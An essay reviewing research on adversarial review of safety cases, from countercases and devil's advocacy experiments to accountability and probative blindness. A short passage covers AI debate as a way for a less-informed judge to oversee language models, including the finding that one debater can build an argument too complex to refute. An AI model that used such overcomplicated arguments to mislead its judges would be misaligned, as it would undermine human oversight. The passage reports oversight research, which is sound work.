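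The third challenge concerns the alarm, which volunteers heard in a quiet room. The author answers that the alarm is louder than a typical television. The challenger replies that this may be true next to the pump, but the carer could be two rooms away. The assessor agrees with the challenger and asks for a test. The company tries the pump in ten homes with a television on and a door closed, and in four of them the carer doesn't hear the alarm within ten seconds. The company adds a pager for the carer to wear and repeats the test, and all ten carers respond in time.

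| Part challenged | Challenge | Answer | Ruling | Change to the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit test log | The flow meter may have been inaccurate | Calibration certificates from before and after the test | Answered | None |
| Subclaim "free flow is prevented" | A carer could open the clamp by hand | Narrower wording | Accepted as reworded | None |
| Link from the listening test to "the alarm is heard in time" | The room was quiet | The alarm is louder than a television | Upheld; closed after new tests in ten homes | Pager added |

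Only one of the challenger's three objections made the patient safer, so a manager who reads only that the team closed all three would be misled. The record also includes the four homes where the alarm failed, while the finished safety case might mention only the pager and the successful second test.

The assessor should have raised the clamp problem again after the rewording. The main claim covers all home use, but none of the subclaims now covers a clamp that someone has opened by hand. The rewording moved the flaw from the subclaim to the step from the subclaims to the main claim.

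Nobody mentioned the kinked tube either. The challenger worked his way through the diagram, and the diagram has no kinked tube in it.

### Starting from the accident

A challenger is more likely to think of the tube if he has to argue that the pump is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, which is a full assurance case for the opposite of the main claim, possibly by a different team. For the pump, the countercase would claim that it can deliver a harmful overdose in home use. It needs to show only one way this could happen, while the safety case has to deal with all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the difference between attacking and defending in computer security.

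Bloomfield and Rushby also note that a completely independent team might build an argument so different from the original that its objections are irrelevant. One remedy is to start from the original and treat each of its claims as a source of doubts. This would keep the countercase relevant, but it would also copy the author's blind spots. In the pump case, reviewers would ask whether the clamp or the software might fail and whether the alarm might go unheard, but they would still miss the kinked tube. It is probably better to use an independent team and accept a few irrelevant objections. As of 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice.

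The SCSC guidance similarly proposes an "unsafe case", either as a separate document or as part of the safety case. It attributes some of the bias to definitions that require a safety case to show that a system is safe. Its own definition calls for an argument that "without bias" makes a case for both the system's safe and unsafe characteristics. The group worries that Leveson's remedy would replace a positive bias with a negative one.

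The group accepts that changing the definition is not enough to remove bias. It also wants people to learn to recognise their biases, including "disconfirmation bias", the habit of scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. It advises managers to encourage people to report hazards, to have someone play devil's advocate in meetings, and to ask "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?"

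Its best idea is that a well-evidenced safety case can succeed even if it fails to show that the system is safe, because people learn something they need to know from it. An author whose employer really believed this would have much less reason to hide a bad result, but an employer with a delivery date may find it hard to believe.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and co-authors proposed that regulators of advanced AI consider a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. This differs from Haddon-Cave's Risk Case, which did not include an opponent arguing against the system's safety.

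Barrett and his co-authors think this kind of opposition works because the two sides have opposite biases, which cancel out or at least correct each other substantially. That is plausible when both sides are judging the same evidence. If the author thinks the quiet-room test is convincing and the challenger thinks it is worthless, a judge who hears both may well reach a sensible view. But opposition doesn't work for a hazard that neither side has thought of. The two sides also need comparable resources, and a challenger with two weeks and a summary is a poor match for a team that has spent three years on the system.

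Their main practical example, an outside review of a missile defence system, appears to be the same study that Leveson describes. If so, the reviewers used hazard analysis to examine the system itself, and the example is weak evidence that attacking a written argument works.

A judge also has to decide what to conclude when a countercase fails. Greenwell and colleagues' list includes "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. They make an exception when someone has searched thoroughly enough for the counter-evidence. The value of a failed attack therefore depends on how likely it was to succeed. If q is the probability that the argument has a serious flaw, and d is the probability that the challenger would find such a flaw, then the probability of a flaw after he finds nothing is

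q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose that q, the probability of a serious flaw, is 30% before the review. If a challenger who would find 90% of serious flaws finds none, q falls to about 4%. If he would find only 40% of them, it falls to about 20%. The formula assumes that he never reports a flaw that isn't there. Barrett and his co-authors leave open whether answering a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. By this calculation, a search that finds nothing should increase confidence, but not by much if the challenger is mediocre.

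### What do the rules require?

Rules about safety cases mostly specify who may review a case, without requiring anyone to oppose it. For example, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades the independence of reviewers from I0 to I3. A review is recommended at I0 and compulsory at I1, and in both cases the reviewer must be someone other than the author. At I2 the reviewer must also come from outside the author's team and have a different immediate boss. At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The safety case for a function in the most demanding safety class needs an I3 review, but even an I3 reviewer can read the case carefully and agree with all of it.

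The European railway signalling standard, EN 50129, also calls for an independent safety assessment. According to the SCSC guidance, a safety case under the 2018 edition has six parts: a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, related safety cases, and a conclusion. None of the six is an argument against the system. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also requires independent assessment and includes long lists of things for authors to consider. The lists may prompt an author to think of a hazard, but the standard doesn't require the assessor to act as an opponent.

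British military aviation still uses much of the language that Haddon-Cave disliked. Under the Military Aviation Authority's definition, quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that an air system is safe". Independent advice was already part of the system when the Nimrod exploded, which shows that appointing an independent adviser can achieve little by itself.

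British nuclear practice comes closer to requiring opposition. The Office for Nuclear Regulation defines a safety case as documents that describe a site's hazards and the measures needed to control them. The SCSC group notes that this definition doesn't appear to require a claim that the site is safe, and presumes that the licence holder decides whether it is after reading the documents. In its guidance to inspectors, the regulator also expects a nuclear operator to have people who can independently challenge its safety decisions, although they don't have to write the case against the plant.

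The Club's own guidance is voluntary, but it asks for more than these rules do: the negative case must exist in some form, and the duty holder must consider it. Its conclusion that dialectic argument "has been shown to be highly beneficial" is too strong. The supporting evidence includes a study of two randomly chosen accidents in which challenging the safety argument might have revealed some of the weaknesses in time, but the researchers already knew that there had been an accident to explain.

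## Do assigned opponents reduce bias in experiments?

Researchers outside safety engineering have studied organised opposition for decades. In 1969 Richard Mason published a study of a planning method in which people argue from opposite assumptions. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reports another 52 studies of this and similar methods since then. Those studies deal with business strategy, and the other experiments below come from psychology, law and intelligence work. None closely matches the review of a safety case, but many compare people who faced an opponent with people who didn't.

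### What taking a side does

Experiments on lawsuits give some support to Leveson's claim that arguing for safety biases an author. In the 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues randomly assigned students, including some law students, to one party in a dispute about facts. After preparing for half an hour, the students tended to overestimate how strong their side's case was, and this often prevented a settlement. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner replicated the effect in 2019.

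Unlike the software testers described earlier, these students had a side to argue. Their views depended on their side, and they can't have chosen the side they already believed, because the researchers assigned sides at random. Leveson says something similar happens to people who write safety cases. But a lawsuit has an opponent whom everyone expects to be partisan, so the effect on an engineer could be larger or smaller.

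The same result implies that a person assigned to argue that the infusion pump is dangerous will probably also overrate his own objections after half an hour, so someone who argues for neither side has to judge them.

### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Management researchers have mostly tested two kinds of opposition. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposal without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second person or group builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy is similar to an adversarial argument review, and dialectical inquiry to a countercase.

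David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in 1986. Groups of business students analysed a company's problems and wrote recommendations. Judges then rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

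*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers over several sessions. The groups with an opponent again made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups, and this time dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy worked equally well. Members of the groups with an opponent reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision. All the groups improved and became faster with practice, which is a reason to keep the same challengers from one project to the next, provided they don't get too friendly with the safety case's authors.

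One explanation is that opposition makes better use of what individual members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either kind of opposition produced significantly better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, while consensus groups did not.

The 1986 result has a serious problem as evidence here. The judges rated written plans and assumptions, and a plan that has survived criticism may be better written without being a better plan. The concern that adversarial review only produces a better-defended document therefore applies to this experiment too.

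Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, made a similar complaint about subjective ratings and repeated the design with a computerised business game. They divided sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition. The groups that used dialectical inquiry budgeted significantly more for factories and research than all the others. Participants also enjoyed the conflict, contrary to the 1986 result. But a larger research budget isn't necessarily a better decision, and with only two groups of managers per method, one unusually bold group could make a large difference.

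Tasks with a known right answer avoid both problems. In a "hidden profile" task, researchers give each group member different parts of the information, and the best option looks inferior until the group combines them. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a task than groups that discussed it freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make the chosen solution harder to carry out.

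This is probably the most encouraging result for safety reviews, because people in the organisation often have the missing information, as they did at QNX and RAF Kinloss, and a critic may get them to speak up. However, Waddell and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink when the hidden information was harder to piece together. They recommend the technique only for teams that already handle criticism well, which are presumably the teams that need it least.

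Reviews of the whole literature are moderately favourable. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better judgments when exposed to a devil's advocate. Nearly thirty years later, Fjermestad found that experiments still favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The two kinds of study differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Still, an assigned critic usually seems better than no critic.

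### Does the critic have to mean it?

An assigned critic does less well than someone who really disagrees. The experiment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) comes closest to Leveson's concern because it measured what information people looked for. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers asked each person which option they preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate.

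Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already like. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate did, and the participants' confidence explained an important part of the difference. This makes sense, because a colleague who has looked at the same problem and reached another conclusion gives someone a reason to be less sure, while a colleague who disagrees on instruction does not.

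If this carries over to the pump, an author whose colleague sincerely thinks the alarm is too quiet may look for a noisy kitchen to test it in, while an author facing an assigned opponent is more likely to look for a better argument that the test in the quiet room was enough.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, that compared seemingly sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, but the messages they received had been written in advance. All the participants favoured a low sum, under $150,000. Some then saw another member argue for a high one. The same arguments were presented in one version as the member's real opinion and in another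 as devil's advocacy that the experimenter had requested.

After facing either a sincere opponent or a devil's advocate, the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere opponent considered both sides. The devil's advocate group wrote more thoughts in support of their own position than the sincere opponent group did.

Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate does the reverse of what people intend, which goes a little further than the comparison she describes. If people produce fewer thoughts supporting their original view when they face a sincere opponent, a devil's advocate will look worse by comparison even if he has no effect. Showing that he strengthens their view would require a comparison with people who faced no opposition, and her account doesn't include one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that role-play is weaker than sincere disagreement, but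 only weak evidence that it backfires.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which tested whether the role of devil's advocate could be made more effective. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a scripted opponent, and then each participant listed as many solutions as possible. The opponent was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the position she was arguing, and one known to believe it. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of the solutions. The sincere dissenter did, even though the third devil's advocate held the same belief, used the same words, and differed only in having been asked to argue it.

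This is a problem for making adversarial review compulsory. Even if a company chooses a challenger who really doubts that the pump is safe, appointing him might lose some of the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they know they can't persuade him to change his position.

She measured how being challenged affects a person's thinking, so her results matter less when a third person rules on the objections. That assessor can judge an objection whether or not the challenger believes it. The pump's quiet-room test would have been just as inadequate if the challenger had privately thought the alarm was fine. Her results matter more while the safety case's author is choosing tests and writing the hazard log, because no assessor is watching then and the author has to want to find problems.

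The best arrangement may be to combine genuine disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two options. The tendency weakened in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and who also had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role gave people who already had doubts permission to keep expressing them. The experimenters left room for debate, however, about whether persisting was irrational.

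A sincere dissenter can help a group without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups that agreed on the wrong candidate beforehand rarely chose the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate, and better still when a member had.

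For a safety case, this suggests putting people with different views on the team that writes it. For the pump, a nurse who has watched families sleep through alarms would be a good choice. The experiments apply less directly to an outside critic, because the dissenters in them were members of the group and shared the decision. A company can ignore an outsider more easily. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983. It later invited Christopher Hitchens, a sincere and fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint, but decided that his argument was irrelevant.

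### Doing without an opponent

Some techniques try to get the benefit of opposition by changing how one person thinks. They are cheaper than assigning a challenger, and would reduce the need for one if they worked well enough.

The classic demonstration of confirmation bias, which assigned opponents are meant to reduce, is an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed people for and against capital punishment two studies of whether it deters crime. One study seemed to show that it does, and the other that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study supporting their own side was more convincing and had better methods.

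*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested ways to reduce bias in two experiments with 150 participants in total. One experiment again used capital punishment, and the other concerned the questions people ask when they test an impression of somebody's personality. Asking participants to consider the opposite worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which did little good. In the capital punishment experiment, considering the opposite meant asking themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

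After the quiet-room test passes, the author can usefully ask what she would have checked if it had failed, and then check those things anyway. The question takes almost no effort and requires no opponent. It is also a better instruction than "be objective", since most people think they already are.

The lawsuit experiments had a similar result. Babcock and her colleagues asked students to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and this eliminated both the bias and the failures to settle. Hawkins's process and eliminative argumentation ask much the same of a safety case's author, so this is some of the best experimental support for either of them. However, the students could find the weaknesses by reading a fixed file, while a safety case's author also has to find hazards that aren't in the file, such as a kinked tube.

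Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed partly to reduce confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks where the evidence is inconsistent with an explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

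Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen half of the analysts a half-day of training in ACH. Everyone then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer.

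| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Drew a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training's one clear benefit was that many more of the trained analysts considered whether a piece of evidence could distinguish one tribe from another. The correlation φ between training and doing this was about 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. But the trained analysts were also less likely to use population shares, a new mistake that was nearly as strongly associated with the training (φ ≈ −0.43). They were about as likely as the other analysts to get the right answer.

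The arithmetic shows why that mistake mattered. The odds between two tribes after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how much better the evidence fits one than the other. The correct answer was the Conda, who made up 30% of the population and ended with a probability of 46%. The Acanda made up 5% and ended with 8%. Therefore

(8/46) ÷ (5/30) ≈ 1.04

which means that the evidence fitted the Acanda about as well as the Conda. The Conda were a much better answer only because there were six times as many of them, and an analyst who looked only at the evidence would have missed this.

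The test was slightly unfair to ACH, because its designer never meant it for calculating probabilities and most of the trained analysts didn't follow it exactly. Only five counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the method requires. More fundamentally, there was little confirmation bias to remove. Of the twenty untrained analysts who scored the evidence, only four relied on supporting evidence alone.

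Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the same analysts' probability judgments and also found no benefit from ACH, but the data came from the same experiment. Independent tests are not much more encouraging. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias on an intelligence scenario. In 2020 Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose which further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only received information about bias both looked mostly for evidence that might clear him. An older study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, found that ACH reduced bias, but only among people with no experience as analysts.

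One well-chosen question did better than a half-day course with a table. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different tasks, but it should worry anyone designing an elaborate notation for doubts.

### Why other people's arguments are easier to criticise

A theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggests that a separate challenger should work better than any of these techniques. *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People producing an argument look for reasons on their own side and stop at the first passable one, because a listener will object if it isn't good enough. People evaluating someone else's argument are more demanding, because they have to avoid being misled. On this view, confirmation bias does much less harm when people who disagree argue with each other than when people reason alone.

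In 2016 Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche and two colleagues tested this by asking participants to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Participants later evaluated explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. By the same logic, the person who wrote the pump's safety case might see at once what was wrong with a quiet-room test in a competitor's.

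The theory requires a challenger who did not write the safety case and who also has some reason to resist its conclusion. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with what they already believed, tried harder to refute them, and judged them to be weaker. This habit is useful in a challenger who doubts the safety case, but one who already believes that the pump is safe will let the case through more easily.

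On this account, an employer matters because it affects what people want to be true. An engineer who handles the company's recalls might therefore be a fiercer critic than an outside consultant who hopes for the next contract. The theory also predicts that people who want the same conclusion will give each other more reasons for it and become more confident. A study by Gregorio Convertino and colleagues, summarised by Dhami and colleagues, provides only a little evidence of this because it had just nine groups of three people. All nine groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in those whose members had similar beliefs.

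Even if the evolutionary account of why people reason is wrong, the finding that people are better critics of arguments they didn't write, and of conclusions they don't like, would still favour a separate challenger.

### Two AI systems and a judge

AI researchers have built the courtroom version of this idea, in which two language models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who couldn't read a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after such a debate, compared with 60% without any help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposed AI systems or a single one. The judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate. A single adviser who argues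 for one answer resembles a safety case without a challenger, so this supports letting an assessor hear both sides, especially one who can't check all the evidence herself. But the debaters in Khan's experiment had the whole story, and the challenger of a safety case may not have the page with the kinked tube. Long arguments are another problem, since safety cases often run to hundreds of pages. In earlier debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that one side could construct an argument so complicated that the other knew it was wrong but couldn't show where.

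### From the laboratory to a safety review

These experiments were short compared with a safety case, which can take a team several years. A participant who has held an opinion for an hour can easily drop it, and a challenger who meets a group once has no time to befriend its members or get tired of being ignored. This is a more serious problem than the common complaint that the participants were students. Fjermestad confirms that the complaint is mostly true of the experiments on business strategy, but opposition also helped Schweiger's middle managers and the employees in the 2002 experiment on information searches.

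A bigger difficulty is that the experiments use problems with known right answers. In a hidden profile, researchers give the group all the information it needs and set up the task so that its first preference is probably wrong. Almost anything that makes the group reconsider will look like an improvement. Many real safety cases are presumably for systems that are safe enough, and there a determined opponent can also delay a good product or persuade people to fix the wrong thing. The experiments on opposition provide little evidence about how often that would happen, and even less about hazards that nobody in the room knows about.

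Nobody in these experiments had a career at stake either. A student loses nothing by changing his mind about a job candidate, but the person who wrote the pump's safety case may have to tell her boss that the launch will be six months late. Research on accountability has found that even expecting to be reviewed can change how people think, sometimes for the worse. Fjermestad also points out that managers and leaders play a clear part in the field studies but are missing from the experiments. In a real safety review, the person who decides whether to act on the challenger's objection is often also responsible for meeting the delivery date.

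## When does expected review make authors defend instead of rethink?

The author of a safety case usually knows that someone will review it, and this can change how she thinks long before the review starts. Psychologists who study accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, have found that it sometimes makes people question their own thinking and sometimes makes them focus on finding reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering. If mandatory adversarial review mostly causes bolstering, it will improve the safety case without changing the system.

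### Before and after taking a position

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that produced both effects. The researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the listener was consistently liberal, some that the listener was consistently conservative, and the rest nothing about the listener's views.

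Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, while others marked their position first. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A 1 meant the person saw only one side of the issue, and a 3 meant they saw at least two sides but didn't connect them.

| Expected to justify opinions to | Thoughts first | Position first |
|---|---|---|
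| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know their listener's views. They seem to have anticipated objections from both sides. Once people had taken a position, expecting to justify it made their thinking simpler, although the drop was only borderline for those who expected to talk to a conservative. Taking a position didn't simplify the thinking of anonymous participants, so the bolstering came partly from expecting a conversation, not from commitment alone. Dogmatic people were no more prone to bolstering than anyone else.

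People who wrote their thoughts first instead moved towards the views of a known audience. They averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale of liberalism if they expected a liberal listener, 4.4 if they expected a conservative and 4.8 if they expected nobody. Some of this shift was probably real persuasion, because it was smaller once the researchers adjusted for the private thoughts people had written. But Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that people sometimes move towards an audience and "snap back" when it leaves.

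These differences are small. Even the most thoughtful group averaged about 2, halfway between seeing one side and seeing two. A simple thought can also be correct, as when an engineer writes only "the tube can kink". Tetlock's earlier experiments are stronger evidence that accountability can improve judgement. In them, people who expected to justify their judgements were less overconfident and paid more attention to evidence that contradicted their first impression.

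The participants also had little to lose. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy if their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. An engineer who has to defend her employer's pump against a hostile challenger is in much the same position, so she may well bolster her position more than the participants did.

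### Applying the conditions to a safety review

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or amplifies them. Accountability favours self-criticism when people learn, before committing to a view, that they will have to justify themselves, when they don't know what their audience thinks, and when the audience asks how they reached a judgement and not just what it was. A typical safety case review meets all three conditions poorly.

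The author has usually committed herself before she collects any evidence, because the format requires her to claim that the system is acceptably safe. Telling her early that a challenger will review her case is not enough, since the participants who took a position first also knew from the start that they would have to justify it. But early notice does seem to be necessary. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, accountability improved how people handled the evidence in a murder trial only if they knew about it before they saw that evidence.

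An author can be committed to the claim that the pump is safe and still be open-minded about how to test the alarm, so the best time to challenge her is before she has chosen the tests. Hawkins's process does this by having authors attack each level of the argument before they write the next. If the review comes after the document is finished, she can change little except the wording. She may then defend what she can no longer change, which Tetlock mentions as the response to accountability that people find most perverse.

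The second condition is harder to meet, because everyone knows which side a challenger is on. An author who hasn't made up her mind may conform to his view and take more hazards seriously, which would be welcome. A committed author is more likely to prepare rebuttals. A project can restore some uncertainty by not telling her who the challenger is or which parts of the case he will attack, but the 1989 experiment didn't test an audience with a known conclusion and unknown objections.

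An experienced author knows what regulators like to read. *Do the Right Thing* studied this kind of pressure outside the usual laboratory setting, with professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. It found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The pump case's author answers to her employer as well as to the reviewer, and the employer decides her next promotion. She may also avoid the problem altogether. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, 2000) studied people who respond to accountability by passing responsibility to someone else, putting off the decision or leaving the situation. In a safety review, that might mean sending a difficult objection to another department and recording it as "in progress".

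The third condition is what the reviewer asks about. Reviews usually end with a verdict on the outcome, so the author succeeds if the reviewer accepts the case. A reviewer more interested in the author's process would ask which alarm tests she considered and why she rejected the noisy kitchen. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* surveys experiments that show the benefits of this approach, but also identifies gaps in that research. In safety work, one danger is that the author may follow a standard procedure just so she can say she did. The reviewer then needs to ask about her actual choices, which takes more knowledge than checking a completed form.

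None of these experiments tested safety case authors. Still, the timing result is a good reason to expect more bolstering when reviewers challenge a finished case than when they challenge a draft test plan.

### Probative blindness

Even if the author never changes her mind, a review could still inform whoever decides whether to launch the product. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe how this can fail too. By their definition, a safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They divide this into three elements:

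- Someone carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
- People intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety.
- The organisation's beliefs about safety don't change as a result.

The beliefs that count are those that influence the main decision-makers, who are often not the people doing the analysis.

The third element is too broad on its own. If a competent team tests a safe pump thoroughly and it passes, the managers have no reason to change their minds, and their confidence is justified. Rae and Alexander deliberately leave correctness out because people can usually judge it only in hindsight. In their case studies, they avoid this problem by counting only activities that the documents link to a cause of the accident.

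Rae and Alexander studied four accidents: the battery failures on two Boeing 787s in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and a series of deaths among workers in an Australian home insulation programme. For each one they listed the safety activities mentioned in official reports and supporting documents. They then removed those with another explanation: activities that nobody had carried out, that nobody had expected to reveal anything, that had changed people's beliefs without leading them to act, or that had no bearing on the accident. They sorted the remaining activities by how each had failed and looked for common causes.

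The 787's battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one battery cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. It documented only one such test. The aircraft's safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. On those figures, the actual rate was several hundred thousand times higher than the estimate.

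On other projects, people received bad news and explained it away. When pressure rose during tests of the cement seal on Deepwater Horizon, the crew attributed it to a "bladder effect" and ran a different test. Shuttle managers wanted engineers to prove that the foam that struck Columbia had made it unsafe, which is much harder than showing that it was safe. A pump author who questions her volunteers' hearing only after a failed test applies the same double standard.

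Rae and Alexander propose seven causes. The right-hand column below is a separate judgement about whether appointing a challenger would remove each of them.

| Proposed cause | Would a challenger help? |
|---|---|
| People already believe strongly that the system is safe | Yes, if he doesn't share the belief |
| The aim shifts from safety to compliance | No, because the review can become one more thing to comply with |
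| Success means not finding problems | Yes for the challenger, no for the author |
| People want certainty and closure | No, because a list of closed challenges satisfies that wish |
| The team lacks the skills or information it needs | Only if he has them |
| Safety staff work apart from designers and operators | Only if he talks to both |
| It is hard to respond to any problem that turns up | No |

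Rae and Alexander present these causes as cautious hypotheses. They picked accidents whose existing accounts emphasised beliefs about safety, and they did not compare them with projects that went well. They also think the same conditions exist in many organisations, perhaps most, so they alone can't explain why only a few have disasters.

An adversarial review can easily meet the definition. Suppose a challenger submits twelve objections to the finished safety case for a pump. The author answers them with calibration certificates, references to standards and narrower wording, and the assessor closes all twelve. The manager who approves the launch receives a one-page summary listing twelve objections raised and twelve closed. The manager already thought the pump was safe and is now more confident of it.

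How much of that extra confidence is justified depends on how good the challenger was. With the earlier figures, a manager who mistakes a mediocre challenger for an excellent one underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of about five. Bolstering makes this mistake more likely, because twelve polished answers make the test look severe.

If the manager had learned from the review that the alarm might go unheard and had launched the pump anyway, Rae and Alexander would not call it blindness. The review would have worked, and the failure would be the manager's.

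### When author and reviewer rely on each other

A review can also make the author's work worse if she leaves problems for the challenger to find. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, because a single fault may defeat all the guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel protected may take bigger risks. In the pump example, the author and challenger might both work from a diagram that doesn't show a kinked tube. The author might skip the noisy kitchen, assuming the challenger will ask for it if it matters. Her company might shorten its home trials because the case has survived a hostile review.

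Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that the problem arises wherever someone has to decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. He also sets out Sagan's model of shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. If n guards each have effectiveness p and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

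1 − (1 − p)^n

Two guards at 60% therefore give 84%. Four at 30% give 76%, barely better than one guard, and six at 0% are useless.

With one author and one challenger, the formula is fairly reassuring. If the author would find 75% of the hazards alone, and each of them finds 60% when they share the work, together they find 84%. If they find equal shares, each would have to drop below 50% before the pair did worse than the author alone. But the formula assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, and two people who rely on the same diagram will tend to miss the same things.

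Bunn's main objection is that nobody had published data on how strong the shirking effect is. He shows that the collapse at six guards disappears if each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value instead of by 15 percentage points. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared fault. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it doesn't supply the data Bunn said were missing.

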